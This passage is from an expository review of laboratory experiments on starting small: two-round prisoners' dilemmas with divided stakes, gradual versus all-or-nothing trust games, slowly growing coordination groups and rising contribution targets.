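| 0 | 50% | no stakes | 40.0 |
| 0.2 | 57% | 43% | 41.7 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 56% | 44.9 |
| 0.67 | 75% | 63% | 46.7 |
| 0.8 | 85% | 55% | 44.5 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 50% | 42.0 |
| 1 | no stakes | 50% | 40.0 |

Joint payoffs peak when two thirds of the stakes are in the second round. Up to that share, everyone who cooperates in the first round is willing to cooperate again with a partner who did the same. Above it, people who would never cooperate in a single-round game start to cooperate in the first round. At s = 0.9 everyone cooperates in the first round, so players learn nothing about their partners from it, and the second round is just like a single game. In their 2016 working paper, Andreoni and colleagues call these first-round actions "cheap talk".

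The theory needs a mixed population, with enough people who never cooperate and not too many who always do. Andreoni and Samuelson also set aside some equilibria they find implausible. In one, everyone defects in the first round because players would take cooperation as a sign that the partner will defect later.

### What happened in the laboratory

In 2002, Andreoni and Samuelson recruited 110 undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin. Each played 20 two-round games, with a new partner every time, for a total of 1,100 games. For each game, a computer randomly chose one of 11 divisions of the stakes, from s = 0 to s = 1 in steps of 0.1. Subjects could see the stakes of both rounds before making their first choice.

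| Share of stakes in second round, s | Cooperated in first round | Cooperated in second round | Average joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | no stakes | 25.4 |
| 0.1 | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 0.2 | 16% | 27% | 27.4 |
| 0.3 | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 0.4 | 24% | 22% | 29.2 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 0.6 | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 0.7 | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 0.8 | 76% | 14% | 30.6 |
| 0.9 | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |
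| 1 | no stakes | 10% | 24.2 |

Average joint payoffs were highest at s = 0.6, where they were 35 per cent above the lowest average. A curve fitted to all the games peaks at 0.65. Players therefore did best when the second round was one and a half to two times as large as the first, about as the example suggests.

Other predictions also held. Cooperation in the first round rose steeply as stakes moved to the second. When all the stakes were in one round, it made no significant difference which round it was. Across all divisions with stakes in both rounds, subjects cooperated 44 per cent of the time in the first round and 20 per cent in the second. These patterns persisted in the last ten games, although cooperation fell overall as subjects gained experience.

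The model also predicts that two players who cooperate in a large first round will not then defect in a small second one. Andreoni and Samuelson find almost no such defections and consider this perhaps the most striking support for the model. But there were few chances to observe them, because only about one subject in six cooperated in the first round when s was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. If partners chose independently, both would have cooperated in the first round in only about eight of those 297 games.

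### Where the extra tokens came from

The result is weakest in the large second round. At s = 0.6, only 16 per cent of choices in that round were cooperative, hardly more than the 10 to 13 per cent in games with all the stakes in one round. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) suggest in *One Step at a Time* that the chance to free-ride may explain this low cooperation.

Each player who pushes instead of pulling adds 2x tokens to the joint payoff, so the table shows how much each round contributed. Moving from a single game to s = 0.6 raised the joint payoff by about eight tokens, about seven from extra cooperation in the small first round. In the model's example, the two rounds contribute equally to the improvement at the best division. Starting small therefore raised payoffs in the experiment but did little to make people trustworthy once the stakes were high.

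Play after mutual cooperation in the first round supports the same conclusion. Both players cooperated in the first round of 232 games with stakes in both rounds. In the second round, both cooperated again in only 26 of these games, and both defected in 127.

Subjects also seem to have cooperated more simply because a round was small. When s was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, they cooperated more in the second round than in the first, contrary to the model. But timing still mattered. In rounds with 40 per cent of the stakes, 55 per cent of choices were cooperative if the round came first and 22 per cent if it came second. In rounds with 10 per cent of the stakes, the figures were 78 and 38 per cent.

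Andreoni and Samuelson acknowledge that their model doesn't explain the effect of size, since it assumes that thresholds are the same at all stakes, and they suggest extending it. The effect may depend on the relative stakes of the two rounds rather than on the amount of money. Behaviour did not differ significantly between sessions in which a token was worth two cents, with a separate fee of five dollars for taking part, and sessions in which it was worth six cents, with no fee.

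Evidence from other experiments is mixed. According to the economist Ozlem Tonguc, Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues found in 2016 that people cooperated less in a prisoners' dilemma as the stakes rose. But *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), a paper on language models that also summarises experiments with people, describes the effect of real stakes on human behaviour as usually modest. In public goods games, for instance, contributions change little.

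### Letting the players divide the stakes

In real relationships, nobody assigns a starting level at random, so Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2019), in *Building rational cooperation on their own*, let the players choose. Before each game, each partner said how many of the ten tokens they wanted at stake in the first round. The computer picked one of the two answers at random, and both partners played that division. They learned the division but not who had chosen it.

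Forty-four subjects played 20 games each under these rules, and another 22 played 40 games. The table sorts them by their average choice, leaving out those who split the stakes exactly evenly.

| | First six games | Last six games |
|---|---|---|
| 20-game sessions: started small | 36% | 54% |
| 20-game sessions: started large | 61% | 36% |
| 40-game session: started small | 45% | 64% |
| 40-game session: started large | 41% | 27% |

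When choices that put everything in one round are excluded, the average share reserved for the second round rose from about 0.46 to 0.56 over 20 games. In the longer session it rose from 0.50 to 0.62. Both trends are statistically significant, but subjects learned slowly. They may have had trouble seeing which division was best, because similar divisions gave similar joint payoffs. At the end of the shorter sessions, almost half of the subjects were still not starting small.

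Joint payoffs again peaked at s = 0.6. Over the last ten games, they were about 10 per cent higher when a player chose the division than when the computer did. This was partly because the computer often picked bad divisions, such as putting everything in one round. But subjects also did better at the same division. When s was 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, payoffs in the last ten games were about 19 per cent higher if a player had chosen the division. This amounts to about 4.4 extra tokens, or a rise of 11 percentage points in the cooperation rate with rounds weighted by their stakes. At other divisions, who chose made no significant difference overall.

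The theory doesn't predict this bonus. In one equilibrium, everyone chooses the division with the highest expected payoff, including people who plan to defect, so the choice reveals nothing about a partner. Andreoni and colleagues suspect that subjects nevertheless treated the choice as a sign of character.

They test this using the fact that subjects sometimes learned their partner's choice. A subject who asked for 0.6 and had to play 0.5 knew that his partner had chosen 0.5, but if he got 0.6, he couldn't tell what his partner had chosen. In the last ten games, subjects who chose a fairly even division and learned that their partner had chosen a different but also fairly even one were 33 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round than subjects whose partner had chosen a very different kind of division. There was no such effect over all 20 games. Learning that both partners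 had chosen a lopsided division reduced cooperation by 12 percentage points over all the games, but the reduction in the last ten was not significant.

Even if the choice of division was a signal, it was probably not about starting small. The divisions that did better when players chose them included an even split and one with the larger round first. In the 2016 version of the paper, joint payoffs in the last ten games were lower at s = 0.8 when players had chosen the division, although the significance of this difference depends on the statistical method. A partner who asks for a very small first round may seem to be setting a trap. People who choose balanced divisions may also be more cooperative to begin with, and Andreoni and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the bonus includes this selection effect.

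Cooperation may also be habit-forming. In an appendix to their manuscript, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018) estimate how much cooperating in both rounds of one game raises a player's chance of doing so in the next, with a new partner. They find a large effect when players choose the divisions and no clear effect when the computer does. But the estimates are imprecise, and the difference between them is only marginally significant.

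### How much depends on a taste for reciprocity

Andreoni and Samuelson recognise that economists can explain almost any behaviour by inventing preferences that produce it. They reply that their assumptions are common to several existing theories of cooperation, and that their model makes new predictions about how the division of stakes should matter. Their data also suggest a mixed population. Of the 110 subjects, who each made 40 choices, only two cooperated more than 30 times and none defected every time.

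The older explanation of Kreps and colleagues requires only a few people who cooperate first and then copy their partner's last move. With two rounds, a selfish player should cooperate in the first if the chance of meeting such a partner is at least x₁/(3x₂). If that chance is 10 per cent, all selfish players should defect in the first round when s is 0.7 and cooperate when s is 0.8. In the experiment, first-round cooperation rose gradually, from 24 per cent at s = 0.4 to 76 per cent at s = 0.8, and Andreoni and Samuelson count this in favour of their model. But the older explanation could also produce a gradual rise if selfish players disagreed about how common such partners were. It also fits the low cooperation in the second round, when selfish players who had been pretending to be such partners would defect.

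The experiment can't show how cooperation develops when a relationship has no known end. Andreoni and colleagues chose a short game to find out whether starting small can help in dealings too brief for anyone to build a reputation. Andreoni and Samuelson also note that predictions are much harder to derive for longer games. They would like to know whether the best ratio of the largest stakes to the first is higher with more rounds.

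An independent replication would be useful even for the two-round game. RePEc, an online bibliography of economics, lists dozens of works that cite the 2006 experiment, but none of their titles indicates a direct replication. The sessions in which players chose the division come closest, but they used students from the same university.

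## Experiments on gradual trust and group coordination

Andreoni and Samuelson's subjects knew that every relationship would end after two rounds. In *Building Trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan studied relationships with no known end and asked whether people do better when they can start small than when they must trust a partner completely or not at all. The option to start small raised joint payoffs in only one of four comparisons and lowered them in another.

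In other experiments, group members have no reason to cheat each other but may doubt that everyone will do their part. Gradual steps have often helped these groups.

### Three levels of trust, or all or nothing

In each round of Kartal and colleagues' game, a sender chooses no, low, medium or high trust. If she trusts the receiver at all, he either returns her trust or defaults. The table gives the baseline payoffs, with the sender's first.

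| Sender's choice | Receiver returns trust | Receiver defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 32, 22 | 20, 42 |
| Medium trust | 44, 36 | 12, 72 |
| High trust | 56, 42 | 0, 80 |

If she chooses no trust, she gets 24 and he gets 15. The all-or-nothing version of the game leaves out low and medium trust.

After every round there was a 75 per cent chance of another, so the sender's discount factor was 0.75. The receiver's payoffs also shrank by a third each round, which lowered his discount factor to 0.5. A receiver who cares only about money therefore defaults on both medium and high trust. Returning high trust forever is worth 84 to him, while defaulting once and never being trusted again is worth 80 + 15, or 95.

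Low trust is different because a bad receiver can gain by waiting to default. If he defaults on low trust, he gets 42 + 15, or 57 in total. If he returns it and the sender moves up to medium trust, he can default then and get 65.5. So bad receivers sometimes behave well at first, like the bad agents in Hua and Watson's trust game.

### When starting small lowers joint payoffs

In the all-or-nothing game, a sender who never trusts gets 24 per round, which is worth 96. If she chooses high trust until the receiver defaults, she gets 224 from a good receiver, who always returns trust. From a bad one she gets nothing in the first round and 24 in every later round, worth 72. With a share μ of good receivers, she should trust if

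224μ + 72(1 − μ) ≥ 96,

which requires μ to be at least 15.8 per cent.

When the sender can start small, a much lower share of good receivers is enough. In the equilibrium that Kartal and colleagues focus on, she begins with low trust, and some of the bad receivers default immediately. If the receiver returns her trust, she either repeats low trust once or goes straight to medium trust, where all the remaining bad receivers default. Anyone who returns medium trust must be good, so she moves to high trust and stays there.

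The next table shows the expected value of a relationship, calculated from the baseline payoffs. The receiver's column averages over good and bad receivers. When 40 per cent of receivers are good, the sender skips low trust and starts at medium trust.

| Share of good receivers | Game | Sender | Receiver | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | All or nothing | 96.0 | 30.0 | 126.0 |
| 12.5% | Gradual | 105.1 | 56.7 | 161.8 |
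| 20% | All or nothing | 102.4 | 92.8 | 195.2 |
| 20% | Gradual | 112.9 | 56.5 | 169.4 |
| 40% | All or nothing | 132.8 | 90.6 | 223.4 |
| 40% | Gradual | 135.2 | 83.4 | 218.6 |

When 12.5 per cent of receivers are good, a sender who has to choose between full trust and none chooses none. Allowing small steps makes some trust possible, and both sides gain. At 20 per cent, she would trust fully if those were her only two choices. Being able to test the receiver first raises her payoff by about 10 but lowers receivers' payoffs by about 36, because good receivers wait for high trust and bad ones have less to take. Once more than half of the receivers are good, she starts with high trust in both games, so the option to test makes no difference.

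Kartal and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. When the share of good receivers is too low for senders to trust fully in the all-or-nothing game, gradual trust helps both sides, unless good receivers are so rare that nobody trusts at all. When the share is higher, the option to start small still never hurts the sender, but over some range it lowers the joint payoff.

A lower joint payoff isn't always a worse outcome. Even when a receiver defaults on high trust, the two players together get 80, about twice the 39 they get without trust. Most of what receivers lose at 20 per cent is the bad ones' gain from cheating. If we counted only the senders and the good receivers, gradual trust would be better at 20 per cent, by 124 to 119, but the all-or-nothing game would still be slightly better at 30 per cent, by 143 to 140.

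### Results from four pairs of games

Kartal and colleagues recruited 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz. Each student kept the same role throughout and played up to about 25 relationships, each with a randomly drawn partner. One of the eight receivers in every group was a computer that always returned trust, and the students knew this. The share of good receivers was therefore at least 12.5 per cent, and higher if some human receivers returned trust against their financial interest.

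There were four pairs of games, each with a gradual and an all-or-nothing version:

- the baseline
- a high-risk pair, in which the sender lost 20 if the receiver defaulted on high trust and got only 4 if he defaulted on medium trust
- a low-return pair, in which she got only 28, 32 or 36 when the receiver returned low, medium or high trust
- a pair with the same low returns in which three more of the eight receivers were computers, programmed always to default

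For each pair, Kartal and colleagues calculated the minimum share of human receivers who would have to be good for a sender in the all-or-nothing game to do best by trusting. The table compares this share with the joint payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff without any trust and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation in every round. It leaves out each subject's first ten relationships.

| Pair | Share of human receivers who must be good | Joint payoff, gradual | Joint payoff, all or nothing |
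|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.8% | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| High risk | 15.0% | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Low return | 23.8% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Low return with defaulters | 41.7% | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Only the differences in the first and last rows are statistically significant. The last two rows give the best controlled comparison, because those pairs differ only in the three defaulting computers. Adding these computers raised the share of senders who chose no trust in both of the first two rounds of the all-or-nothing game from 43 to 61 per cent. The share in the baseline was 22 per cent.

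When senders could start small, 54 to 69 per cent opened with low trust, depending on the game. In relationships that lasted at least two rounds, 46 to 58 per cent of senders followed the equilibrium prediction in those rounds, compared with about 11 per cent expected from random choice. Another 9 to 19 per cent built up trust in some other gradual way. The equilibrium strategies also earned senders the most on average, so a sender in the gradual game was right to use them even where the game as a whole produced less.

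One prediction failed. Senders were predicted to do at least as well, and usually better, when they had the option to start small, but their payoffs rose significantly only in the pair of versions with the defaulters. Even there, senders in the gradual version did only about as well as if they had never trusted anyone, while those in the all-or-nothing version did worse.

The likely reason is that receivers behaved differently in the two games. Human receivers offered high trust in the first round faced the same payoffs in both games, but they tended to return it more often in the all-or-nothing game. Kartal and colleagues suggest that frequent testing may signal that senders expect people to default, which weakens receivers' wish to behave well. Alternatively, the gradual game may make subjects think harder about their financial incentives. The difference also developed over time, so it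 could come from receivers' experiences in earlier relationships.

*A mechanistic model of trust based on neural information processing* (2024) includes signals of this kind in a theory of how people decide whom to trust. In this theory, people start with small risks to balance three aims: protecting themselves, learning about the other person and sending a social signal. Most economic models of starting small include only the first two aims. If a cautious first step can offend a trustworthy partner, these models overstate its value.

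Kartal and colleagues conclude that gradual trust is useful where people have good reason to distrust strangers and can be a waste where they don't. Because non-profit lenders care about borrowers' welfare as well as their own losses, the researchers suggest that these lenders test whether progressive lending starts too low.

### Growing a group instead of the stakes

A different problem arises when a project is only as good as its weakest contribution. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, used a game in which each member of a group chooses an effort from 1 to 7. Weber's instructions described this as finishing sections of a report. A player's payoff in cents is

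20 + 20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 10 × (own effort).

If everyone chooses 7, each gets 90 cents, and nobody can gain by doing less. A player who dropped to 6 would save 10 cents of effort but lose 20 because the group's lowest effort had fallen. A player who is certain that the others will cooperate therefore has a reason to cooperate too, even in the last period, whereas in a prisoners' dilemma the same certainty would give him the best opportunity to cheat. But everyone choosing 1 is also an equilibrium, since one person's extra effort would not raise the group's lowest effort.

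Coordination is difficult because players can't be sure what the others will do. Choosing 1 guarantees 30 cents. Choosing 7 earns 90 cents if everybody else does too, but loses 30 cents if anyone chooses 1. If everyone chooses either 1 or 7, then 7 pays more on average when the chance that all the others will choose it is above one half. A player with 11 others who choose independently has to be about 94 per cent sure of each, compared with 50 per cent for a single partner.

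Earlier experiments fit this reasoning. In the studies Weber brings together, 86 per cent of pairs had reached the highest effort by the fifth period, while every group of eight or more had fallen to the lowest effort.

Weber therefore started with two people and slowly added others until 12 were playing. Everyone knew the schedule in advance. In some sessions the newcomers had seen the lowest effort in every earlier period, and in others they waited in a separate room and knew nothing about the group's past. Weber compared both kinds of session with groups of 12 that played together from the start. The table shows the fourth period in which all 12 were playing.

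| | 12 from the start | Grown, newcomers informed | Grown, newcomers uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Players choosing 7 | 5% | 30% | 0% |
| Players choosing 1 | 22% | 31% | 97% |
| Sessions where the lowest effort was above 1 | one (at 4) | five (two at 7, the others at 5, 4 and 3) | none |

Three of the nine groups with informed newcomers kept the highest possible effort as they grew, which no large group had done in the earlier experiments. Slow growth without shared information failed in every group, and the lowest effort had fallen to 1 by the time those groups had eight members.

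The evidence is promising but not strong. When Weber treats each session as a single observation, the advantage of the informed groups over the groups of 12 is only marginally significant. Also, four of the nine informed groups had collapsed by the period shown in the table.

One of the growing groups collapsed. Its members seem to have learned that the lowest effort fell by one whenever somebody joined. Later, several expected the next fall and lowered their own effort in advance. People can therefore learn from a series of small steps to expect decline as well as success.

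The number of people who could spoil the result grew during these sessions. The level of cooperation did not need to grow, because almost all the pairs had reached 7 before anyone joined them. So this is not gradualism in the sense of rising cooperation or stakes, although it uses past success in a similar way.

### Raising the target for a fixed group

Ye and colleagues kept the group fixed and changed the stakes. In each period, every member either contributed a required amount or didn't, and the project succeeded only if all of them contributed. Ye and colleagues randomly assigned subjects to one of three paths:

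- a high target from the start
- a low target that jumped to the high one after a few periods
- a low target that rose to the high one in steps

Groups whose target rose in steps coordinated most successfully once the stakes were high. The most important comparison is with groups whose target rose in a single jump, because they also had a chance to succeed at something easy first but still coordinated less successfully.

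Ye and colleagues explain this with a model in which people learn from each period what to expect of the others. An example shows why the size of the steps could matter. Suppose four people can each contribute to a project. If all of them do, each gets back twice what she paid, and otherwise the contributors lose their money. To break even on average, a contributor needs at least an even chance that the other three will all contribute. Suppose also that each person has a private limit on how much she will risk, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 50.

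If the target is 14 from the start, the chance that the other three players all have limits of at least 14 is 0.72³, or about 37 per cent. That is too low for anyone to contribute, even though all four players would be willing to risk that much in 27 per cent of groups. The table shows how earlier success changes a player's confidence.

| What the group has done before | Chance that the other three will risk 14 |
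|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% |
| Succeeded at 2 | 42% |
| Succeeded at 12 | 85% |

Success at 2 rules out only the most timid partners, and a group learns nothing more by repeating it. A group that goes up by 2 at a time has at least an 85 per cent chance of success at each step, so it can reach 14 whenever all four members are willing.

This example depends on the private limits. If everyone cared only about expected money, the required odds would be one half at every target, and people who contributed at 2 would also contribute at 14. Smaller stakes alone would then change nothing, as in the plain repeated prisoners' dilemma. The belief-based explanation works only if people are more cautious when more is at stake, or at least expect others to be.

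Other mechanisms could produce the same ranking of the three paths. People may get into the habit of contributing and keep it up if nothing draws their attention to the change. They may also see a sudden jump as the start of a new game, in which the old understanding no longer holds. Either could explain the poorer results after a jump without assuming that people reason carefully about the other members' limits.

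### Letting success set the pace

A fixed schedule keeps raising the target even after a group has failed. In *Overcoming coordination failure using a mechanism based on gradualism and endogeneity*, Kamijo, Ozono and Shimizu consider two changes to it. One raises the highest level a group can aim for only after the group has coordinated on the current best outcome, and the other makes the next game easier after a failure. They find that gradualism alone does not always work, but that tying the pace to the group's own results can strengthen it. Their laboratory experiment supports a mechanism that combines gradualism with both changes.

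Weber reports something similar from a further experiment, in which one subject acted as manager and decided how quickly the group grew. All four managers began too fast, and the lowest effort fell. Two of them started again more slowly and ended with groups of 12 whose lowest efforts were 6 and 7. This suggests that people underestimate how slowly they need to go, at least until they have failed once, though four sessions are too few to show that flexible growth is better than a fixed schedule. In Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, where the players chose the stakes, subjects also needed many games before most of them started small.

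### Mixed results for incremental investment

Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001), in *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*, suggested that players are willing to contribute if they believe that others are contributing similar amounts. A cautious player who commits a little at a time can avoid contributing far more than the rest of the group.

Kurzban, Rigdon and Wilson (2008), in *Incremental approaches to establishing trust*, tested a version of this idea with two players. The first mover could make small but increasing investments in the second. They compared this with three alternatives: a single investment, a series in which each investment had to be smaller than the last, and a series with no restriction.

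The results were mixed. People generally cooperated more when they could invest repeatedly than when they had only one chance, and those who could choose seemed to prefer building trust gradually. But comparing repeated investment with a single investment is a poor test of gradualism, because the two differ in the number of rounds as well as in the path. Duffy and colleagues found that several rounds raised contributions even when subjects couldn't see what others had given. To show that a rising path is better, an experiment has to compare it with other paths of the same length. A preference for gradual trust doesn't show this either, because first movers may prefer a path that protects them even if it leaves the pair with less, as senders did in Kartal and colleagues' baseline.

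Trust may even weaken as a relationship goes on. In *Trust among Strangers*, Ho and Weigelt (2004) used a multistage trust game and found that players were more reluctant to trust in later stages. Players were also more trusting and more trustworthy when the stakes were larger, which surprised Ho and Weigelt and is the opposite of what the explanation based on private limits requires.

### Why the experiments disagree

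The experiments differ in whether anyone can gain by cheating, in what grows and in what they compare gradual steps with.

| Experiment | Can someone gain by cheating? | What grows | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kartal and colleagues | Yes, the receiver | Level of trust, if the sender chooses | Full trust or none |
| Weber | No | Size of the group | Full size from the start |
| Ye and colleagues | No | Required contribution | High target from the start, or a jump to it |
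| Kurzban and colleagues (2008) | Yes, the second mover | Amount invested | One investment, falling investments or free choice |

Differences in the last column explain much of the disagreement. Large groups that start at full size nearly always fail in Weber's game, so growing slowly can hardly do worse. In Kartal and colleagues' baseline, about two thirds of senders were willing to trust fully when they had no smaller option, so gradual trust could help less. Their pair of treatments with the defaulters is closer to Weber's case, because most senders there would not trust at all without small steps.

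The experiments also measure success differently. Weber measures how well a group coordinates once it has reached full size, and Ye and colleagues measure how groups do at high stakes. Neither measure counts what people give up on the way, such as the periods most of Weber's subjects spent waiting to join. Kartal and colleagues count the payoffs from the whole relationship, which lasted only four rounds on average. Since a sender might spend two or three rounds testing a good receiver, many relationships ended before the sender could recover the cost of the test. In longer relationships, the same test would probably cost a smaller share of the total payoff, so the loss in their baseline may overstate the cost of gradual trust between long-term partners.

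Success at a low target in Ye and colleagues' game is fairly reliable evidence of willingness to cooperate, because nobody gains by pretending to be willing. Returning low trust is weaker evidence, because the receiver may only be waiting for a better chance to default. In the baseline, 59 per cent of human receivers returned low trust in the first round, but only 24 per cent of those offered high trust immediately returned it. A sender who took 59 per cent as the share of honest receivers would trust far too many people.
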